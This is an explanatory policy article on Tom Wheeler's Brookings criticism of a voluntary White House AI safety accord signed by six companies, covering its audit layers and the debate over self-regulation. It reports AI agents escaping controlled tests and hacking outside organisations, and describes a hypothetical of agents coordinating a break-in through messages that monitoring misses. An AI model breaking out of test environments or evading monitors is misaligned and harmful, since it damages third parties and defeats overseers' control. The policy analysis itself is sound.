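# The Brookings criticism of Trump's "morally binding" AI accord

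## The signing, the critic and the events behind them

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to put controls on their AI systems and to have outsiders assess whether those controls work. The accord is voluntary and states no penalty for a company that breaks it, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a criticism by Tom Wheeler, a former head of the federal agency that regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale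 of their own oversight. Neither man disputes that AI companies should check their systems, but they differ over who decides what the checks cover and whether anyone outside the companies should be able to enforce them.

### Models, agents and audits

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or other output. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Most of the signatories build such models, while Nvidia mainly makes the chips that run them.

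Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent takes actions. Its developer connects a model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and gives it a goal. The agent then works through a series of steps with little or no human direction. A chatbot's wrong answer harms someone who relies on it, but an agent's wrong action can reach a computer that belongs to somebody else, as happened in the summer of 2026.

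An audit is an examination of an organisation's records or practices against a standard. A company's own staff or an external auditor can carry it out. Every audit needs a scope (which systems, risks, period and evidence it covers) and criteria (the standard the auditor applies). If a company runs ten models and asks a firm to examine one of them over three months, using documents the company picks, even careful and honest work will leave the other nine unexamined. And if the criteria are the company's own written policy, the company will pass by following that policy, however weak it is.

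In self-regulation, companies write, apply and check the rules for their own conduct. An enforceable standard is a rule that an independent body can check and back with a sanction. The accord falls between the two because it brings in an outside auditor but no outside authority. Trump placed it nearer to self-regulation when he praised the companies for "self-policing".

### Wheeler and Brookings

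Wheeler is a visiting fellow in governance studies at Brookings and was chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. His Brookings biography, *Tom Wheeler*, credits him with leading the FCC work that produced net neutrality rules, consumer privacy protections and stronger cybersecurity. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or giving priority to those who pay.

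Before he regulated the cable and wireless industries, Wheeler had been president of the cable companies' trade association and later chief executive of the wireless companies'. When President Obama, a fellow Democrat, chose him for the FCC, some people worried that a former lobbyist would go easy on his old employers. Their worry seemed justified in 2014, when the commission under Wheeler advanced a plan that would have let internet providers sell faster delivery to websites. After a public backlash and a speech by Obama in favour of stricter regulation, Wheeler proposed banning the practice, and the commission adopted the ban in February 2015.

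Wheeler has both argued the industry's case to a regulator and run the regulator, so he comes to the accord knowing first-hand how much it matters who writes the rules. His experience may also incline him towards the remedy he knows best, a federal agency with power over a concentrated industry. However, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in the podcast episode *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, present him as favouring more agile regulation, probably through a new agency, because he thinks the existing ones lack the culture, structure and staff for the job.

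He opposed voluntary rules long before the accord. In July 2024 he and Blair Levin called for an enforceable agreement on uniform safety standards in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*. In March 2026 he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, asked who was "in charge of those in charge" of AI. In September, before the signing, he published *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. The October article applied this settled view to a new case, and probably no purely voluntary text would have satisfied him. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), published three days after the signing, independently reached a similar judgement, that the accord's success depended on binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

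Brookings takes money from some of the companies concerned. The March article with Baer, Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are "general, unrestricted donors", meaning that their donations are not tied to a particular project. Google and Meta signed the accord, but Amazon did not. A July article by Wheeler, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), lists only Google and Meta. Both disclosures add that donations do not influence the findings. Any influence would probably soften criticism of the donors, and Wheeler was attacking an arrangement that two of them had just accepted, so the funding gives little reason to discount his argument.

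### 29 September at the White House

Trump began the day at the launch of America.gov, an AI chatbot meant to help people navigate government services. He promised there to "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". He presented the accord hours later and plainly saw no conflict between it and these remarks.

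Trump then had lunch with the executives and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. The seating chart Trump posted showed Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, on his left. Huang and Musk signed the accord, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day.

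After the closed-door lunch, Trump led the executives out to the White House driveway, where presidents seldom speak to reporters, and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. According to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), he pulled Zuckerberg forward to speak about the "robust internal controls" that the companies had agreed to develop. Trump likened the accord to a constitution. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, adding that the companies understood they had to do it. He spoke of a board of about ten people to watch over the effort and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Late that evening he posted the text on Truth Social, his social media site.

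Not every signatory sounded as pleased. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development, had just signed the accord when he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that "how we address those risks is still under discussion". His remarks suggest that he saw the accord as a first step, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes him calling it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

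The accord's odd title comes from an order Trump gave the same day, telling the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The administration uses the term for AI in general, while elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. Signing the accord doesn't require believing in AI of that kind.

Events at OpenAI showed how unsettled the companies' own safety practices were. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and the next day Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Basu recounts that while Altman was on stage at the developer conference, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A defender of self-regulation could point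 to the halted rollout, and a critic could point to the dismissed warnings.

### Why the signing came when it did

The hacking had become public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, which neither company knew at first. A week later Anthropic reported that its own models had escaped a test and got into the systems of three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). By 11 August Meta had also disclosed an autonomous hack, as ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) noted, so half of the accord's future signatories had reported such an incident.

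Huo (2026), in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during testing, while a heated debate over how to regulate AI was still far from settled. The incidents did not involve products in customers' hands, and the public learned of them because the companies disclosed them. But a developer has the most control over what its model can reach during testing, and the barriers failed there. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press on the day of the signing that the consequences of such incidents would grow as the models improved.

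Alarm was rising inside the industry too. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Leaders of the major AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted, arguing that China would benefit. Congress offered no quick alternative because the Republican-led House was in recess until November.

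People living near the data centres that train and run AI models complained of noise and feared that the sites' heavy electricity use would raise their utility bills. Opposition came from both parties, which was awkward for Republicans ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. Trump gave much of his attention on the driveway to data centres. He said the companies would put money into local schools or help to bring down energy costs, and predicted that the centres would become "very popular". The industry also had a stake in Trump's political success. The Straits Times noted that Brockman and his wife had given a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president.

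Then there were the polls. From 17 to 20 September Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The results appear in Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worried that they had not |
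| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Which matters more, developing AI safely or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Is AI having a positive or negative effect on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |

A smaller majority supported a slowdown than worried about the companies, and nearly a third of respondents had no view on slowing down or gave none. Even so, the results conflicted with Trump's position on the race with China, the issue he cared about most. Lange also reports that many respondents lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. Nine days after the last interviews, Trump praised the executives in person for policing themselves.

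Only the White House could say whether the polls or the election decided the date. The Associated Press reporters described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. It is too early to tell from polling whether the meeting calmed those fears. On 8 October the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC published a survey in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) dates the data to September, so the survey is little or no evidence of how the public received the accord.

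## What the accord asks of the companies

Polls and the coming election may explain why the White House wanted an agreement, but one of the companies produced the first draft. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who were seated together at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping of China the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Stan draws on reports by Semafor, which relied on three unnamed sources, and Politico, which relied on five. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

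Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". That aim probably explains much of the vagueness. Rival companies had only days to agree, and a deadline or a named auditor might have given one of them a reason to refuse. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text fills one page, with a second for the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes or closely paraphrases the text clause by clause and gives the document a second, plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

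### Who signed and who did not

| Signatory | Office | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Anthropic |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | Google |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Meta |
| Greg Brockman | President | OpenAI |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive | Nvidia |
| Elon Musk | Founder | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Trump also signed the accord, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying, "I signed it as president." But only the companies make promises in it, so his signature doesn't commit the government to anything.

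Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies build AI models and rent out computing power that other developers depend on. Their absence is a large gap if the accord was meant to cover the whole industry. It is also a step back from 2023, when both companies joined voluntary safety pledges to President Biden.

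### The four layers

The accord begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have robust processes for resolving problems promptly, and they promise four layers of controls and audits to that end. The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee.

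The accord's text does not define "frontier model." One company could count every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while another could count only its newest release. Nvidia, as a chip maker, could reasonably conclude that little of the accord applies to it.

In the first layer, the companies promise "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use. Capabilities are what a model can do, and alignment is how closely its behaviour matches what its developers want. A developer might test, for example, whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and whether it tries to deceive its testers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the monitoring is to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats".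 The word "like" leaves the list open, so a company may choose whether to add areas such as fraud or harm to children.

In these areas, the companies promise only to monitor. If a company discovers that its model can help someone make a chemical weapon, it has already met this part of the accord. The accord sets no level of danger at which the company must hold the model back. The second layer calls for a remedy to "any issues", but the company decides whether the discovery counts as one.

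The promise about hacking is stronger because it is about results. The controls are to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Anthropic alone had reported four by then. The clause is not limited to training and deployment, so it seems to cover testing too, which is when those break-ins happened.

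The word "unintended" sensibly leaves room for models to test security, since companies do hire others to break into their networks and find weak points. But it also makes the clause harder to apply, because it is unclear whose intention counts. The owner of a computer cares whether they gave permission, regardless of what the model's developer intended.

Under the second layer, each company is to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that problems get fixed. Each company decides what powers its team has. The team might be able to stop a launch, or only advise the people who decide on launches. The managers who run the controls may also run the team that checks them. If the team can only advise, executives could ignore it, as OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored internal safety warnings before the summer's hacking.

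Under the third layer, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company picks the auditor, since the accord does not assign that choice to anyone else, and presumably also pays. It can decide how long the work lasts and what the auditor may see. The accord does not define "independent", so a firm that earns most of its income from the company it examines could qualify. The accord also leaves open whether to use an auditor or an evaluator. In AI, an evaluator usually tests the model itself, while an auditor may look only at records and procedures.

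The words "as intended" let the company set the standard it is audited against. Suppose a company designs a filter to block most requests for help with dangerous viruses, knowing that one in ten will get through. An auditor who finds that it blocks nine in ten can truthfully report that the filter operates as intended. The accord does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether one in ten is too many, though a company could choose to ask its auditor.

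The audit clause covers the controls, not the AI systems themselves, although The Straits Times reported that the auditors would assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. In a later sentence, the signatories state that the four layers will give the company, its customers and the public confidence that "the technology" is operating as intended, which is more than an audit of the controls can show.

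In the fourth layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the work and receives reports from the teams operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also ensure that the problems they identify are fixed. This is the most useful of the four promises for a company where executives ignore warnings, because it gives the staff who raise them a route to the directors. However, the text does not guarantee that the committee will receive unedited reports, or give it the power to halt a model's release. It also does not specify whom the committee must be independent from. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it is not obvious which board is meant.

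### Publication, dates and failures

The audit reports go to each company's board, and no company promises to publish or summarise them, name its auditor, or send the findings to the government. The reports are still supposed to give the public confidence. Companies with good results will have a strong reason to publish them, which may make the others' silence look suspicious, but that pressure to publish would come from the market and the press rather than the accord.

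The accord has no timeline and no penalties, as Stan notes. A company that has not hired an auditor a year after signing will not have missed a deadline, and a single audit would arguably satisfy the accord. If an audit finds a serious fault, the company has promised to fix it, but has not promised to do so by a particular date or to stop using the model in the meantime. The accord names nobody to whom a worried employee or customer could complain if the company fails to fix the fault. The board of about ten people that Trump mentioned on the driveway might have filled that role, but he was only considering it, and it is separate from the company committees in the fourth layer.

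There is a good reason for some of this vagueness. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. AI changes so fast that a detailed technical test written in September 2026 could be useless within a year. Other experts, including Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the broad language. Pascal argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Narayanan's point justifies not fixing technical tests in advance, but it does not explain why the accord lacks dates or why the companies did not promise to publish their audits. A duty to publish once a year would not go out of date when the models improved.

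### Meetings, future laws and "morally binding"

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices as their models advance. The accord has no other way to fill its gaps. If the six companies agreed on a common standard, an auditor could judge each company against that standard instead of the company's own intentions, and customers could compare the results. But the companies would write the standard themselves, and the accord gives no role to the government or independent scientists. It also does not specify whether a company must follow a standard it dislikes.

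The accord's sentence about legislation is cautious: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." No signatory asks Congress to act or promises to support a bill. Basu reads the sentence as leaving room for a tougher federal regime if one proves necessary. The sentence does make it harder for the six companies to argue later that requiring audits by law would be unreasonable in principle. But a law that codified only "these steps" would have the same gaps, because companies would have to hire an auditor but would still choose the auditor and the standard.

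The Biden administration linked its own voluntary pledges more clearly to future regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents them as steps that companies could take "now" while the government "moves urgently on regulatory action". The accord gives no sign that regulation is coming, but its signatories say that they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law requires it, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

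The firmest language in the accord the companies signed is the word "committed". The phrase "morally binding" does not appear in any of the wording that news reports quote from the document. ANI's report puts the phrase in quotation marks in its opening sentence, which could suggest that it comes from the text, but Rugaber and colleagues and Mascellino both attribute it to Trump's remarks to reporters.

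### What the companies had already promised

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. The clearest precedent is the set of pledges that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, followed in September. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the main pledges: internal and external testing before a product's release, spending on cybersecurity and on safeguards against insider threats, labels for AI-generated content, and the sharing of information about risks and vulnerabilities.

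Five of the accord's six signatories had already promised both internal and external checks three years earlier. Only xAI is missing from the 2023 lists. The older pledges were more demanding in some ways, because they required testing before release and included a promise to share information about risks. The accord does not require its audits to take place before release, and it omits the promise to share information. It mostly adds organisational measures: an internal team to check the controls and a board committee to receive the reports. It also has outside reviewers check the controls around a product rather than the product itself. This could be an improvement for AI agents, since a test before release cannot catch everything an agent might do afterwards.

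Regular meetings on best practices also had a precedent. Shortly after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, its aims included advancing safety research, formulating best practices for frontier models and helping companies share information with lawmakers and academics. The accord's meetings will cover similar topics, but without Microsoft.

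In early August, eight weeks before the signing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The accord gives the government no such role. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public could read only the accord.

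## Wheeler's argument and the case for the accord

The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP. Such a short text leaves the companies to work out most of what it means in practice. Wheeler's main objection, in October, was that they remain "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight". By scale he presumably meant how much staff, time and computing power a company puts into checking, as distinct from what it checks. On this view, a company could keep every promise in the accord while checking very little.

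### What Wheeler and Baer argued in March

Wheeler had already asked who makes the rules for AI companies six months before the accord, in an article he wrote with Baer for Brookings. The article responded to the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress that the White House had released on 20 March 2026. Wheeler and Baer called the framework's aims, including protecting children and promoting innovation, worthy, but thought that it "mistakes symptoms for causes" because it listed the harms of AI and ignored the people whose decisions had produced them.

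Wheeler and Baer drew their evidence from the previous generation of technology companies. They attributed the loss of privacy, the spread of misinformation and market concentration to business decisions. In their account, firms such as Google, Amazon and Meta fought regulation so that they could make their own rules, then kept the profits and left society to deal with the harm. Wheeler and Baer expected many of the same firms to do this again with AI, because a handful of companies control the most capable models, the computing power and the software that links models to other businesses' products.

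They proposed four principles for dealing with that power:

- **Accountability:** the people who control AI should answer for the consequences of their decisions.
- **Access:** other businesses should be able to connect to models and computing power on fair terms.
- **Agency:** competitive markets, working within public rules, should decide the future of AI, rather than a few chief executives.
- **Action:** the government should set enforceable rules, check that companies follow them and provide remedies when they don't.

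They wanted an expert federal agency to carry this out. They pointed out that earlier technologies, from railways to atomic power, had needed institutions with authority and expertise.

The accord does little for any of this. It may improve accountability inside each company, where a board committee will receive the audit reports, but it doesn't affect access, leaves the chief executives in charge and provides no remedy. But the March article also had a weakness. Wheeler and Baer treated machines escaping human control as a doomsday scenario and called the concentration of decisions in a few hands the "more immediate and tangible risk". The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July was far from doomsday, but it was immediate and tangible, and the accord addresses such incidents directly.

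### The argument in steps

Wheeler's thesis is about a freedom that the companies keep, and his title is a verdict on the accord. It takes several steps to get from one to the other. The following reconstruction fills them in from the accord's terms and the March article:

1. Each company decides what its safety controls cover and how thorough they are.
2. That decision limits what the company's auditor and board committee can find.
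3. Companies have commercial reasons to check less than the public would want.
4. No outside body can make a company check more.
5. Therefore the accord is not enough.

Wheeler's conclusion needs all four premises. If companies had no reason to check too little, their freedom to choose would do little harm. If a regulator could overrule a poor choice, letting the company choose first would matter much less. The accord's defenders rarely answer Wheeler by name, but most of their arguments bear on at least one premise.

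### Who decides what the controls cover

The accord's text supports the first premise, with an exception. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies promise controls against unintended hacking. A company that ignored biosecurity would therefore break its word. But each company decides how much work to do in each area. For biosecurity, that could be anything from an afternoon of test questions to months of work with outside biologists. Wheeler's objection is therefore stronger on the scale of the oversight than on its scope.

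The deadlines that the companies have since accepted do not change this. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each of the six has committed to having "minimum internal standards" for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Because the standards are internal, each company apparently writes its own, and one company's minimum could be far below another's. The White House's AI task force agreed the dates with the companies, so the government has influenced when they will act but not, so far, how much they must do.

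The strongest reason to leave the choice to developers is that they know their systems best. They have seen the training data, the failed experiments and the odd behaviour in tests, and an outsider might need months to learn as much. Sacks also placed the responsibility on developers in a September interview, which CBS News ran before the signing as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He thought fears about AI harming people were "becoming a panic".

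Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to let them design the controls, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much control is enough, because that depends partly on how much risk other people should have to bear. An aircraft manufacturer knows its new airliner better than any regulator does, but it still needs a regulator's certificate before airlines can carry passengers in it. The summer's break-ins also cast doubt on how much the developers knew. OpenAI did not realise at first that its agents had got into another company's systems, which is the kind of incident the accord is supposed to prevent.

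The second premise follows fairly easily from the first. Suppose a company monitors its agents' internet traffic but not the messages they send to one another. An external auditor who assesses whether the monitoring is "operating as intended" will look at the internet traffic. If the agents use their messages to plan a break-in, the auditor could do flawless work and still miss it, and the board committee would read a reassuring report.

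*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg answered such worries by pointing to several layers of checks. Layers are useful when each can catch what the others miss. If a tired employee overlooks a fault in the internet monitor, the auditor may well find it. But extra layers help much less with a danger the company never set out to monitor, because every reviewer starts from the same list of dangers.

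Still, the company's choice limits but doesn't fully determine what reviewers find. A conscientious auditor could write in the report that nobody had examined the agents' messages, and a worried director could ask for a wider audit. The accord allows both steps but doesn't require either, so the public would be relying on the character of the particular auditor and director.

### Whether companies will choose to check too little

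Wheeler and Baer's history suggests one commercial reason for weak checks: outsiders bear much of the harm. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger has to find and repair the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than one that counts everybody's. AFP adds Google to the developers that had admitted to such hacking by the time of the accord, and says the victims included government agencies.

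Competition gives companies another reason. Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University who was dean of its engineering school for a decade, argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that a company with stricter standards than its rivals "simply falls behind them". Even if its executives sincerely want to be careful, a company that spends two extra months testing a model can lose customers to rivals that release theirs first. "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them," he writes. Companies can also stay out of the accord altogether. Microsoft, which holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as AFP notes, did not sign and faces no penalty.

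Trump saw the commercial pressure working the other way. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters. This argument has some merit. A company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and investors, and would probably bring on the regulation it had hoped to avoid. Altman told CNBC on the day of the signing that OpenAI needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases", meaning well-supported arguments that a system is safe, so that people would be less anxious. OpenAI had just halted a rollout, even though doing so put it at some disadvantage.

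But fear for the company's future works best against harms that are large, visible and easy to trace. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write thousands of convincing scam emails, the victims may never learn which model wrote them, and its developer's reputation won't suffer. A company also can't lose more than it's worth. An accident that cost society ten times the company's value would hurt its shareholders no more than one that cost exactly its value, so the threat of ruin gives them too little reason to guard against the worst accidents.

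Some of the companies' own leaders have asked for limits, which suggests that the firms don't always want less oversight. Fauchet describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to agree on common limits to their models' capabilities. They would not exceed those limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Because the limits would be common, each company could accept them and keep its position relative to the others, without the disadvantage that Fauchet says a company would face if it acted alone.

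The third premise is therefore most convincing about a company acting alone, and the accord might help companies act together. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If all six promised to spend the same two months on testing, none would lose ground to the others, and Wheeler's argument would be weaker even if no regulator had acted. Each would still have to trust the others to keep the agreement, and all six would have to accept that Microsoft and foreign developers might not wait. The accord does not oblige the six companies to make such an agreement.

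### Whether anyone outside can correct them

Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other," and AFP quotes Musk as describing the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Rivals would make good inspectors in some ways, because they have the expertise and would gain from exposing a competitor's mistakes. But the accord gives no company the right to inspect another, so it provides less scrutiny than Musk's remark describes. Even with access, the companies might prefer to settle matters quietly, because they share an interest in avoiding scandals that might lead to regulation.

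Johnson made a more modest case, calling the accord a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations" and saying that the industry's leaders would provide "oversight and transparency". Public expectations have some force, because a journalist or a large customer can now ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. The transparency is less evident, because the audit reports can stay private. An outsider could learn that an audit had taken place without learning what it covered, and Wheeler is worried about what the audits will cover.

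The companies also answer to laws that are separate from the accord. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's view that product liability should discipline AI, rather than an approval regime. Companies would then pay for the harm their defective products cause, instead of needing permission before releasing them. If courts award large damages for a dangerous model, they can pressure the company from outside to check more, although only after people have been hurt. Pascal, a critic of the accord, also called for legal liability, so support for it is not limited to the accord's supporters. Liability also does little to defend the accord itself, since courts would impose it with or without the accord.

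The European Union goes further, exposing the same companies to fines of up to 3% of their global turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). A company with $100 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $3 billion. The fourth premise is therefore true of the accord but too strong as a description of the companies' whole legal position. It is less clear how much Americans gain from the European rules. A company that improves a model for European customers may well sell the same version at home, but it could also keep a model off the European market or run a risky test that European officials never hear about.

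A defender could also concede that the accord gives no outside body power, but argue that this is for the best because any rules such a body wrote would soon be out of date. Narayanan's remark to Rugaber and colleagues about balancing regulation with innovation is relevant to this argument. A law that required today's best monitoring method might keep companies from replacing it with a better one next year. Even Fauchet, who wants binding limits, expects that any standard agreed today "will need revisiting within a year or two".

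This is a serious objection to a regulator that spends years writing detailed technical rules. It is less serious if the regulator asks each company to justify what its controls cover and orders a wider audit when the justification is poor, because the company could then change its methods as often as it liked. Wheeler is closer to Narayanan on this than their verdicts on the accord suggest, since he has argued for agile regulation and doubts that the existing agencies could manage it. In his July article for Brookings, he even urged governments to accept a standards proposal from AI executives, as long as government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the United States could build an agency that keeps up with the technology. Narayanan's general point about balance can't settle that, and neither can the examples of railways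 and atomic power, which changed more slowly than AI does.

### Enough for what?

All four premises could be true and the accord could still be enough for some purposes. Its signatories described a modest purpose. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and the text allows that its steps may one day become law. If the purpose was to get rival companies to accept, in writing and within days, that outsiders should assess their controls, the accord succeeded on the evening Trump posted it. The deadlines are also some evidence that it was a real start. In September the companies had promised to hire auditors without saying when, and less than ten weeks later they had agreed to do so by 31 December. Wheeler's argument weakens this defence only if the accord makes further steps less likely, for example by persuading Congress that the problem is under control.

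The accord might also be enough to help directors run their own companies, although Wheeler's premises limit this benefit. A board is better off if it knows which dangers its company monitors and reads an honest report on how well the monitoring works than if it hears only from the chief executive.

Preventing another break-in is a harder test. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that the audit was the most powerful tool in the document but would not stop such incidents. He is right that an audit only assesses the barriers around a model, and that engineers have to build and repair them. But the same is true of an audit required by law. An agency with the power to order repairs could make a difference if it acted before the next incident.

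Wheeler's argument is strongest on public confidence, which the signatories said their controls and audits would provide. People outside a company won't know what it chose to check, have reason to suspect that it chose too little, and can't get anyone to look further. The accord may make them more confident, but it gives them little reason to be. Public confidence is also the fairest standard for judging the accord, because the companies chose it themselves.

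The March article would set a much higher standard. If the purpose is to spread power over AI more widely, the accord falls far short, as would any agreement about safety checks. Even a law that forced every company to accept a government auditor would leave the same few firms in control of the models and the computing power. A reader can therefore accept Wheeler's criticism of the accord without accepting his and Baer's whole view of the industry.

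"Enough" can also mean good enough compared with the alternatives, and supporters of the accord can point to how slowly governments agree. On 21 September, eight days before the signing, a group of over 20 countries, Germany and Canada among them, declared that tests and independent reviews should be compulsory for the most capable models. AFP reports that the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign the declaration, so it lacked the two countries that lead in AI. A voluntary accord between six companies could start at once, while a treaty might take many years.

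Sacks made a grander comparison when he called the White House meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries agreed on how to run the world economy after the war and created the International Monetary Fund and what became the World Bank. The accord, by contrast, has six companies from one country and creates no institution. Sacks may have meant that it could begin a lasting order, but it is too soon to tell whether it will.

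The argument from slow diplomacy has two further problems. Trump is one reason diplomacy is slow. On the day of the signing he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China on AI "because we're leading", although the two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. More importantly, Wheeler and Baer asked for an American agency, which Congress could create without waiting for China or anyone else. The difficulty of reaching a treaty therefore doesn't show that the accord was the best available choice.

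### How other critics differ from Wheeler

The difficulty of reaching a treaty is a much bigger problem for Fauchet. Like Wheeler, he does not trust the industry to police itself, but a strong American regulator would not satisfy him. He thinks that if the United States adopts guardrails and China or Europe follows different rules, the effort "becomes symbolic at best". He wants the leading companies to agree on limits and ways to verify them, and then to take that agreement to governments around the world. He finds hope in the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is encouraging about restraint but less so about verification, because a nuclear explosion is far easier to notice than a company quietly training a model past an agreed limit.

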